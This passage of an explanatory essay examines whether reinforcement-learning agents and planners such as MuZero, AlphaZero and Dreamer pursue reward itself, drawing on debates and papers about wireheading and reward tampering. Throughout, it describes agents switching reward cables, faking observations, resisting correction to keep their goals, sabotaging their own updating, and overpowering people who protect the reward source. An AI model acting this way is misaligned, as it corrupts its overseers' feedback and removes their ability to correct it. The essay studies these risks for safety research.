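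Whether a system counts as an agent is a separate question. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but those trained by supervised learning to reproduce given answers are not. He argues that reinforcement learning responds to the instrumental value of outputs, so it produces systems that exploit their outputs' effects on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. Q-learning does this without a world model, so on Butlin's account a Q-learner that keeps returning to T1 after the reward falls should still count as an agent, although it fails the LoCA test.

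## Does a planning agent maximise reward or its own learned value estimates?

Most planners can't look ahead to the end of a task, so they predict the rewards for a few steps and use a learned value function to estimate the rest. Past rewards shaped this function, so it can be out of date or wrong about situations the agent has never met.

Suppose a planner in the maze has learned that the cheese is worthless, but its value function still gives the cheese room 1.0 and the water room 0.6. Turning and eating are separate actions, so if the planner looks only one step ahead, it predicts no reward for either turn. It then compares the stored values of the two rooms and turns left, towards the cheese. If it looks two steps ahead, it predicts a reward of 0 for eating the cheese and 0.6 for drinking the water, and turns right. The planner has the same model and value function in both cases, and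 only the search depth differs.

### The planner's score

In MuZero, each simulation gives the plan it follows a score:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

The rewards r₁ to rₙ are the model's predictions for the next n steps, and v is the learned value of the state the plan reaches. Schrittwieser and colleagues set γ to 0.997 for Atari games.

To see how much each part contributes, suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step indefinitely. The value of any state is then 1/(1 − γ), or about 333, and the predicted rewards make up 1 − γⁿ of the score:

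| Steps searched | Share from predicted rewards | Share from learned value | Error in v that would equal all the predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 14% | 86% | 16% |
| 500 | 78% | 22% | 349% |

Predicted rewards and the learned value estimate contribute equally to a plan's score when the plan is about 231 steps long. With MuZero's 50 simulations per move in Atari, predicted rewards would make up at most 14% of the score, even if every simulation extended the same line of play. MuZero chooses an action every fourth frame, so 50 steps cover about 3.3 seconds of the game.

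Predicted rewards can decide the agent's choice even when they make up a small share of the score. If two plans lead to states that v rates equally, the agent picks the plan with the higher predicted rewards. But a small error in v can reverse this choice. In a five-step search, overrating one final state by 1.5% has the same effect as all five rewards together (see the last column of the table).

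The learned value v comes from reward indirectly. In Atari, MuZero trains v towards ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. If rewards are steady, the real ones supply 3% of that target and an earlier estimate supplies the rest. Real rewards still spread back through the estimates over many updates, as in temporal-difference learning.

### Searching without any reward

In chess and Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game and γ is 1. If a simulation stops before the end, its predicted rewards are all zero and its score is v, so a search in the opening of a game of Go compares almost nothing but learned estimates. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, also used the results of fast playouts to the end of the game, but AlphaZero dropped the playouts.

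When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result from the rules. MuZero's search has no access to the rules, so it uses the value network's estimate even for a finished game. For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues left the reward predictor untrained and trained the value network to keep predicting the same result if a simulation continues past the end. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row, the values stayed accurate as long as the search didn't go too far past the end.

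MuZero plays Go at a superhuman level by comparing value estimates, without predicting a reward for any move. Those estimates are closely tied to real rewards, because in board games MuZero trains them directly on the final result.

### Turner and Gwern on AlphaZero

In 2024, Turner and Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, argued online about whether AlphaZero optimises reward. Gwern had mocked the idea of setting AlphaZero aside as an annoying exception to Turner's claim about reward, and Turner answered that the claim holds for AlphaZero too. AlphaZero learns an evaluator from past reinforcement, then uses search to improve on that evaluator's judgements. Turner argued that the whole system might still aim at something that went with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger", rather than at the reward signal itself. He would agree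 that reward was the target if most of the optimisation came from searching directly on reward. That is true of AIXI in theory, although Turner thinks AIXI would be a bad way to use computing power. He said it isn't true of AlphaZero, which was still extremely good without its tree search.

Gwern replied that AlphaZero does optimise reward. He described the network as a cache of the search, which saves the program from recalculating the value of each position. Adding a cache to a function doesn't change which function it computes. If the search expands far enough, it reaches finished games, and the true results replace the network's estimates and any errors in them. The network also learned those estimates from reward.

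As evidence, Gwern pointed out that Go and chess programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make winning more certain, and take large risks when they are behind. Suppose one move wins by a single point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by one, while another wins by thirty points 80% of the time and otherwise loses by ten. The second move has a better average margin, 22 points compared with 0.9. But if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the first move averages 0.90 and the second 0.60. A program that had come to value territory would play the second move, whereas a program with accurate estimates of its chances of winning would play the first.

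Gwern's examples are good evidence that these programs don't mainly pursue pieces or territory, but they don't fully answer Turner's objection, because Turner counts winning itself as something that merely accompanied reward. AlphaZero's reward is calculated from who won, and the world it searches contains only the board, so no move can change the reward without changing the result. Turner and Gwern could therefore agree about every move AlphaZero will make and still disagree about whether it pursues reward or winning. Settling that would require something like the lever in the maze, and an answer to whether a planner's predictions of reward are about the signal or the events that normally cause it.

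Turner's criterion is also difficult to apply, because how much search contributes is separate from how much of its score comes from reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches improved MuZero's play much more in Go than in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Across the Atari games, the policy network played well even without search. MuZero's search therefore contributes more in Go, where its score includes no predicted rewards, than in Atari, where the score includes them.

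### Do the errors wash out?

Gwern is right about what happens with unlimited search, because Monte Carlo tree search eventually converges on optimal play if it has the true rules, as AlphaZero does. The formula that guides the search gives an untried move a bonus that grows as the search tries other moves, so the search eventually tries every move to which the policy network gives any probability.

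The search can take a very long time to try a move that the policy network considers unlikely. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 99.9%, and simulations of that move have averaged 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other move is better, but the network gives it only 0.1%. With MuZero's full formula, and without the random noise it adds when generating training games, the search first tries the better move after about 56,000 simulations, while MuZero runs 800 per move in board games.

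An endless search also gives MuZero a different guarantee, because MuZero searches a learned model. In Atari, the weight on v falls below 1% about 1,530 steps ahead, so a deep enough search would depend almost entirely on predicted rewards. But He and colleagues found that the errors in these predictions grow with every step. In tests by Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero's Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its model was too inaccurate. In board games, however long MuZero searches, it relies on the value network to recognise which finished games it has won.

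If a planning agent's search is too short, its choice depends on learned values that may be out of date. This helps explain why MuZero didn't adapt immediately in the LoCA test.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how far AlphaZero falls short of perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a computer can calculate the best move. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero in the standard way and compared its moves with an exact solver's in 60 games for each setting. They also trained a second version whose policy network learned partly from the solver's best moves, without changing the search or the number of simulations.

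| Game | Standard AlphaZero: games without a mistake | Standard AlphaZero: moves matching the solver | With solver's help: games without a mistake | With solver's help: moves matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 34 of 60 | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 60 of 60 | 100% |

On both Chomp boards, the standard version made its first mistake on the first move of every game. Its play matched the solver consistently only near the end, when few squares remained. One would expect this of a planner that relies on learned estimates until its search can reach true results. On square boards, which have a simple winning strategy, it found a winning move whenever there was one.

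The Connect Four figures probably exaggerate the problem. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so a slower win can count as a mistake even though AlphaZero gets the same reward for it. But Kong and colleagues report that AlphaZero also gave up winning positions, which does reduce its reward.

At practical search depths, search doesn't eliminate the network's errors, and what the network has learned strongly affects which moves the search finds. This supports Turner's view that AlphaZero's behaviour depends heavily on its learned components. It doesn't show that AlphaZero pursues something other than winning, because a program that was trying to win but misjudged positions would also make mistakes. Gwern likewise said that a planner can optimise reward without being omniscient. A consistent tendency to give up wins for some particular thing, such as keeping more squares on the board, would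 be evidence of a different goal, but Kong and colleagues didn't look for such a tendency.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge joined the 2024 discussion with a distinction he had set out in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out the best action for the situation it is in:

a = argmax over a of score(s, a)

An amortised optimiser learns from a set of situations and good solutions to them. Training finds the parameters φ (phi) of a function f that make its outputs as close as possible to those solutions:

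φ = argmin over φ of Σ loss(f(sᵢ; φ), aᵢ)

In a new situation s, the agent only has to compute f(s; φ). Training takes a lot of computation, but this is spread, or amortised, over all later decisions. Reinforcement learning has no ready-made set of correct actions, so model-free methods use substitutes such as temporal-difference targets or policy gradients.

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best possible action, but an amortised optimiser would still be limited to the best prediction its training data support. Millidge gives the example of chess, where a tree search can play arbitrarily well given only the rules and enough computation, while an amortised player would have to learn from millions of games. He thinks a direct optimiser could start to behave very differently once it had enough computing power, whereas an amortised agent's behaviour in new situations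 is limited by how well its network generalises.

Millidge argues that direct optimisers target reward, while amortised agents generalise behaviour that previously led to reward. He describes AlphaGo and EfficientZero, a later system based on MuZero that learns from less experience, as hybrids. Both are direct optimisers at their core, but they use a learned policy to guide their search and a learned value function to end it early. The commentary *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* suggests treating direct and amortised optimisation as two ends of a spectrum. This fits the planner's score, in which a larger n gradually shifts weight from stored values to predicted rewards.

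However, an agent can optimise directly without optimising reward. MuZero's search in Go is direct because it compares moves in the current position, but it compares them by learned value. If the value function had learned to count captured stones, the same search would find good ways to capture stones. The search also tends to select positions that the value function overrates. If a hundred plans are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring plan will be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. MuZero reduces this problem by averaging over simulations, but averaging doesn't help if the value function makes the same mistake about many similar positions.

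### The raspberry and the blueberry

In his earlier debate with Christiano, Turner described an agent that might deliberately turn down a larger reward. The agent has always received a reward of 1 for getting a raspberry, and now wants raspberries. It then faces a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. Turner argued that the agent need not take the blueberry, because it can predict that the reward would train it to seek blueberries and that it would then collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze.

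Another commenter called this a "bizarre combination" of abilities, because the agent can predict how a reward will change it but doesn't act on its prediction of the reward itself. He said a sensible planner would take the blueberry unless other considerations intervened. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero would take it, but he didn't report running the experiment.

The two sides make different assumptions about how the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose the agent expects to collect 100 more raspberries if it avoids the blueberry and 20 if it takes the blueberry, with no discounting and no later blueberries.

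| Plan | Score if the agent values only raspberries | Score if the agent adds up predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the blueberry | 100 | 100 |
| Take the blueberry | 20 | 120 |

Turner's agent judges the future, including its own future behaviour, with a value function shaped by training on raspberries. It can predict that the blueberry will bring a reward of 100 without counting that reward in favour of the plan to get it. The commenter assumed instead that the planner adds predicted reward to a plan's score, and that training then updates the value function to match what the planner finds. He argued that if EfficientZero avoided rewards to avoid being changed, it couldn't learn at all, because every newly discovered high-scoring plan would change it in the same way.

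He is probably right about EfficientZero, if its model predicts the reward correctly and its search reaches the blueberry. With a discount factor of 0.997, a blueberry 200 steps away would still be worth about 55, far more than a nearby raspberry. MuZero and its descendants also don't model how training will change their own parameters, so they couldn't avoid the blueberry for Turner's reason. But they might still fail to get it. If the blueberry is beyond the reach of the search, the agent depends on the learned value of the maze, which could be close to zero if it has never found anything there. And if it has never encountered a blueberry, its reward predictor may not predict 100 even when the search reaches one.

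Turner's agent would need a model of its own training and a value function that doesn't simply follow predicted reward. Another commenter defended the second assumption, saying that designers give planners learned value functions to help them decide sensibly when their models predict no immediate reward. Turner said he didn't know when a planner's concern about being changed would outweigh its prediction of a larger reward.

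A participant in the same discussion noted that even an agent that wanted only raspberries might take the blueberry so that training would change it less. Byrnes replied that the prediction depends on what training strengthens. If training selects whole policies by their total reward, an agent can protect its interest in raspberries by getting as much reward as possible. If each reward strengthens the particular thoughts that led to it, taking the blueberry could make the agent want blueberries, so it would do better to avoid them.

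## Does a learned reward predictor track the reward signal or the world behind it?

Whether a planner takes the blueberry depends partly on what its reward predictor outputs for something it has never tried. The same problem arises when a planner could tamper with its reward. Suppose a robot cleans a room while a monitor on the wall rates the room's cleanliness from 0 to 1. The monitor sends the rating to the robot through a cable, and the number that arrives is the robot's reward. The robot's reward predictor could learn either of two rules:

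- The room rule: reward equals how clean the room is.
- The cable rule: reward equals the number that arrives through the cable.

Both rules fit every past trial perfectly. Their predictions differ only when the number doesn't match the room's cleanliness, for example if the robot plugs the cable into a device that always sends 1. If the room's cleanliness is then 0.6, the room rule predicts a reward of 0.6 and the cable rule predicts 1. A planner that ranks plans by predicted reward will keep cleaning if it has learned the room rule, but will switch the cable if it has learned the cable rule.

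### Why an advanced planner might test the cable

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would end up with the cable rule. They analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Such an agent may conclude that the goal is the sending of the reward. Every reward the robot receives comes through the cable, so its experience can never contradict the cable rule, though it might contradict the room rule.

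The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. To find out whether reward depends on the box or on the camera, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will match the paper. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera reads.

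Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Applied to the robot, they are:

- Hypotheses: the agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for how its environment works, including where reward comes from.
- Rational learning: it weighs the costs and benefits of finding something out, and acts accordingly.
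- No strong bias: it doesn't start out heavily favouring the room rule over the cable rule.
- Cheap experiments: a test that separates the two rules would cost it little.
- Possibility: an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
- Superiority: an advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, such as people, at any contest it is possible to win.

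The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test. The last two make the result dangerous, because the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera, and people trying to stop it would fail.

A small calculation shows how the assumptions about learning, bias and cost work together. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step by cleaning, and switching the cable takes one step. If the cable rule is right, the robot gets 1 on that step and on every later step. If the room rule is right, it gets nothing on that step and then goes back to cleaning. Let q be the probability the robot gives to the cable rule, and N the number of steps it plans for. Trying the switch has a higher expected return than never trying it if

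0.4qN > 0.6(1 − q)

| Steps the robot plans for | Probability of the cable rule above which it tries the switch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% |

A robot that plans far ahead would run the test even if it thought the cable rule very unlikely, while one that cares only about the next step would run it only if it thought the rule more likely than not. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as a possible safeguard.

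### Where the argument could fail

Turner's view conflicts with the assumption about hypotheses, because an agent that isn't trying to get reward may have no reason to work out where reward comes from. Cohen accepts that a chess agent could collect reward at a superhuman level by trying only to win, but he thinks a more general agent could not. Suppose an agent plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of success, experiment to learn what produces it, and then do more of that. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward, and expects an agent that has learned the strategy to try it elsewhere.

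The example shows that a general agent needs to learn from reward, but not that it would tamper with the reward. People also use the score to learn how a new game works, and most of them wouldn't count editing the score as winning. A commenter on Cohen's essay compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he wants. Turner made a similar point about addictive drugs. Cohen, like Christiano, thinks people are a poor guide here, because some of their desires, such as sexual attraction, are innate rather than learned from reward.

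Cohen himself thinks the assumption about bias would fail for an agent that had only seen chess boards. "The world is a chess board, and winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records who won. He expects agents that do economically useful work to need a model of the real world, and such a model would make the physical source of the reward easier to represent.

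An agent might also not act on its curiosity. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates the assumption about rational learning. He thinks ordinary engineering could also violate it by accident, if developers keep an agent's behaviour close to that of the people it learned to imitate. Dreamer 4's training includes a penalty that does this. Cohen allows a 40% chance that this assumption will fail for at least 40% of dangerously advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid his argument. He describes this and his other estimates as deliberately optimistic.

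The argument also assumes that the test is possible, a seventh assumption that Cohen admits he should have stated separately. If an agent knows that it will receive no more rewards, nothing it observes later can distinguish the two rules. Cohen thinks it should then pursue a weighted average of both goals. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, and would also work to raise the number on the box. A copy of MuZero with frozen weights couldn't learn from the test either, because its reward predictor would stay the same whatever happened after it switched the cable.

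No existing planner comes close to meeting all of these assumptions, as MuZero's unreliable predictions about unfamiliar moves suggest. The argument is about future agents that might meet them, and it also assumes that these agents rank plans by the reward they expect to receive.

### Byrnes: desires attach to concepts

Byrnes rejects that starting point. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides a model-based agent into two parts. One part plans, choosing whatever it finds most desirable. The other, an updating procedure he calls a demon, compares how desirable the agent found a situation with the reward that arrived, then edits the agent's desires to reduce the difference. Because this procedure doesn't understand the world, it has to use rough rules, such as giving credit to whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

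In an agent like MuZero, desirability corresponds to the outputs of the reward predictor and the value function. Byrnes would describe the whole system as maximising reward, but the planner pursues whatever it has come to desire. It can desire only things that its world model represents, so it can desire the reward signal only if it has a concept of that signal and the concept has received credit.

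An agent can therefore expect a large reward without wanting it. Byrnes points out that people become addicted to cocaine by taking it, not by reading about how it affects the brain. Someone who has only read about it may be sure it would feel intense and still not be drawn to it.

Byrnes gives three considerations that affect how strongly an agent will come to want reward itself.

Credit may go mainly to whatever was active just before the surprise. The agent sees and unwraps candy before the reward, whereas the reward signal arrives too late to get much credit. The signal could get more credit if the agent can foresee it and is thinking about it just before it arrives.

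A concept that already predicts the reward also keeps later concepts from gaining credit, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". Children learn early that eating candy is rewarding. When they later learn that certain brain signals accompany the same experience, the reward no longer surprises them, so the brain signals get no credit. Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 1.0 by adding up the weights of the concepts it has in mind, and changes the weights only when the prediction is wrong. If it learned about candy first, candy has a weight of 1.0 and the signal stays at 0. If it had both concepts from the start and always thought of them together, each would end up at 0.5.

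Blocking lasts only as long as candy keeps predicting the reward. If the reward doubles after the agent has learned about the signal, the two concepts share the new credit, so candy's weight rises to 1.5 and the signal's to 0.5. If the signal sometimes arrives without candy, only the signal receives the credit on those trials. Over many trials of both kinds, candy's weight would fall towards 0 and the signal's would rise towards 1.0, because only the signal predicts every reward. Errors in the reward therefore favour a desire for the signal, much as Christiano argued for model-free agents.

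Byrnes's third consideration is that a learning system may have built-in preferences (priors) about which concepts get credit. He thinks parts of the brain may favour simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas. This would make a desire for "the reward signal in my brain" harder to acquire than one for a sweet taste. An artificial agent that receives its latest reward as an input might still come to desire the reward signal, because the signal would be among the simplest things it senses.

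Byrnes also distinguishes between weak and strong drives to wirehead, or pursue the reward signal itself. An agent with a weak drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a strong drive cares about nothing else. Byrnes expects agents to develop the weak drive, because food, friendship and other concepts will also have received credit. He thinks almost everyone has roughly this kind of drive, since people like to feel good but also care about other things. The trash-collecting robot that would usually have pressed its reward button had a weak drive, so even a weak drive can lead to tampering when the agent gives up little by doing it.

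He doesn't think this makes such agents safe, because an agent that understood the updating procedure would by default try to sabotage it to stop it from changing what the agent wants. He also suggests that developers could look for the concept of the reward signal inside the world model and hold its desirability at neutral, though this would require much better tools for interpreting networks.

Cohen and Byrnes disagree mainly about how new knowledge changes an agent's evaluation of a plan. Cohen's agent treats the source of reward as a fact about the world. If it read a wiring diagram, it could predict more reward for switching the cable before ever touching the cable. Byrnes's agent can correct its desires only through rewards it has actually received. It could know from the diagram that the device sends a 1 and still not want to switch the cable. But if it ever switched the cable, by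 accident or out of curiosity, the unexpected reward would make switching more desirable.

DreamerV3 and MuZero are closer to Byrnes's description, because both train their reward predictors on rewards the agent actually received. However, each predictor takes the world model's internal state as its input. If that model represented the cable and the device, the predictor might assign a high value to the switch before the agent had ever tried it, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which account is right.

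### Designs that aim planning at the world

Some researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by changing what the planner maximises. Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that agents designed to maximise expected reward will often work against people's goals. He proposed value learners, which are uncertain about what they should maximise. The designer gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each assigning a value to possible futures, and the agent weights each function by its probability (LessWrong, *Value learning*).

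Suppose the cleaning robot thinks there is an 80% chance that it should value a clean room and a 20% chance that it should value a high number in the cable. If it switches the cable and leaves the room at 0.6, the plan scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. If it cleans the room until the monitor reports 0.9, the plan scores 0.9 either way, so the robot cleans.

This works only if the probabilities respond to the right evidence about the utility function, and Dewey's proposal requires the designer to specify what counts as evidence. If the designer treats every reward as evidence that the agent is doing well, a reward of 1 after the switch will raise the probability that the cable is what matters. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, also have the agent use reward to learn about a utility function instead of maximising the reward directly, so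 their design depends just as much on what a reward is taken to mean.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent could interfere with its reward. It could change the reward function, the program that converts information about the world into a number. Or it could feed false information to an unchanged reward function, as a self-driving car might do by exploiting a GPS fault that makes it appear to have arrived.

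To deal with changes to the program, they examine an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007. A standard planner maximises the rewards it will receive, including those from any reward function it installs later. Everitt and colleagues' planner instead judges all future states by the function it has now:

Standard planner: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

Current-function planner: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Here S_t is the state at a future time t, Θ_t (theta) is the version of the reward function in use at that time, and Θ_k is the version in use when the agent makes its plan. If the robot could install a function that always returned 1, the standard planner would count a reward of 1 for every later step. The current-function planner would give the plan a low score because the room would still be dirty.

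Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of squares on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user on one square will correct the mistake if the agent passes, and the agent can change the function itself by stepping on certain other squares. They worked out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

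| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard planner | Changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Current-function planner that expects its later choices to follow any new function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-function planner that ignores how a new function would affect its later choices | Does not avoid the user, is corrected, and collects diamonds |
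| Agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about its goal | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An agent that judges futures by its current function may still resist correction. If it foresees how a new function would change its behaviour, it has a reason to protect the old one, even when the old one is wrong, just as Turner's agent avoided the blueberry to keep collecting raspberries. A planner that ignores this effect has no such reason, because it makes each plan as if it would keep following its current function, even if someone is about to change it.

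These results depend on assumptions that may fail outside the grid. One is that nobody else can react to the contents of the agent's reward function. If other people could inspect it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. Another is that the planner can run its current reward function on imagined states. Byrnes's agent can't do this, because it learns about reward only by receiving it.

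Cohen thinks Everitt and colleagues solve the wrong problem. He argues that a planner that already has its reward function doesn't need to model it as a changeable part of the world, so it would never plan to change it. He is more worried about false inputs, because a planner could keep its reward function intact and build other machines to supply whatever observations the function scores most highly.

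Everitt and colleagues recognise this problem and examine a solution that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, which is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of its latest observation. In a second grid, the agent can see only four squares and gets reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can also add fake diamonds to its own view. A standard planner fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal. If the agent's model also represents where the real diamonds are, a reward function that uses this information gives no reward for the fakes.

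Representing where the real diamonds are improves the agent's predictions, because it can clear its view and see them again. Hibbard's design therefore suits a model like Dreamer's, which has to predict observations, better than one like MuZero's. If reward came from the camera, MuZero's model might represent the number of diamonds on the lens and leave out the real ones.

Someone also has to specify for the reward function which internal states mean "diamond in the goal area", and those states can change during training. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model first represents 90% confidence in one state of the world as (0.9, 0.1) and later as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed.

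Cohen considers Hibbard's approach unworkable because he thinks it requires designers to build a perfect world model by hand. Everitt and colleagues allow a learned model, such as a recurrent neural network, but their solution works only if the reward function can interpret that model's beliefs accurately. They haven't shown how to build such a function, and they leave testing on practical learning systems to future research. A planner that never tampered with its reward would still need a reward function that described the task correctly.

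### Planners that exploit their own models

A planner can also fail to get reward because it finds mistakes in its world model. For example, in *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to survive in a room from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs from the far wall. The agent learned entirely inside a simulation generated by its world model, and its score was the number of time steps it survived.

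In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, and could sometimes make a fireball disappear as it formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. The agent could read the world model's internal memory, which probably made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. With very little randomness, the simulated monsters hardly shot at all, and the agent survived an average of 2,086 out of 2,100 possible steps. In the real game it averaged only 193 steps, slightly fewer than an agent that acted at random. With much more randomness, it averaged 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

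Another remedy is to keep simulated experience short. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of introducing a serious error, about 26% of 15-step rollouts will contain one, compared with 98% of 200-step rollouts. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Michael Janner and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for simulated robots on short, model-generated rollouts that started from states the agent had actually visited. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the model's predicted returns for a policy closely matched the policy's actual returns. Janner and colleagues concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

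These experiments show that training or planning inside a model favours whatever the model scores highly, whether or not the model is right. They don't show that an agent would tamper with its reward. If the Doom agent tries its trick in the real game, it gets hit by a fireball, and training on that experience can correct the model. But if the cleaning robot switches the cable, it does receive a reward of 1, and further training on that experience will strengthen its reward predictor's association between switching the cable and reward.

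## Can trial-based training produce a planner inside the network?

Designers gave Dreamer and MuZero a world model and a procedure for using it. Model-free training supplies neither, but a network that works out the consequences of its actions may earn more reward than one that doesn't. An agent could therefore learn from executed trials alone and still plan when it acts. The best evidence that this happens comes from the puzzle game Sokoban.

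### An agent that plays better after waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban using policy gradients with a learned baseline. The agent's reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and −0.01 for every step. The network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has no component trained to predict the next board and no built-in search. But its memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square, and it processes each board several times before it moves. The version researchers have studied most has three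 layers and runs them three times per move. Each run is called a tick.

After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. An earlier agent that simulated the future with an explicit world model solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent stand still for a few steps at the start of each level. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. Neither the board nor the network's weights had changed, so the extra computation must have helped, as extra search helps MuZero. This behavioural evidence doesn't establish that the network plans, because learned rules of thumb might also need several steps of computation.

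### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. This definition doesn't require a separate world model.

They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and which way. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had 160 adjustable weights, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes still did far better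 than similar ones given the board instead of the network's activations.

Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board and found that they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Often several routes grew at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. This resembles parallel bidirectional search, whereas MuZero searches only forwards from the current position. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent stood still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra ticks, the plans became more accurate predictions of what it later did.

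A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels in which the agent normally chose a short route over a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. The routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. The table shows how often the agent solved the level using the long route, compared with control trials in which the added patterns were random but similar in size.

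| Layer changed | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely between random patterns, but the probe patterns worked much better on average in every case. The plans also became readable at about the same point in training that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

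The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of individual examples. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also found plans in a DRC agent, and could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they couldn't find a separate value for each competing plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

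They also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first five steps of a level. The plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent stand still for six steps first removed about three quarters of the early circles. Training had apparently strengthened circling because it gave the agent more time to plan. In their version of the game, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a six-step delay lost 0.6, compared with the 10 earned for finishing a level.

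### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. The paper identifies 59 of them as path channels, which store routes. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

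The network builds a route in four overlapping stages:

1. It marks possible first and last moves on the squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each mark by a square or so at a time, either straight ahead or round a turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps or all of it.
4. If two routes lead away from the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

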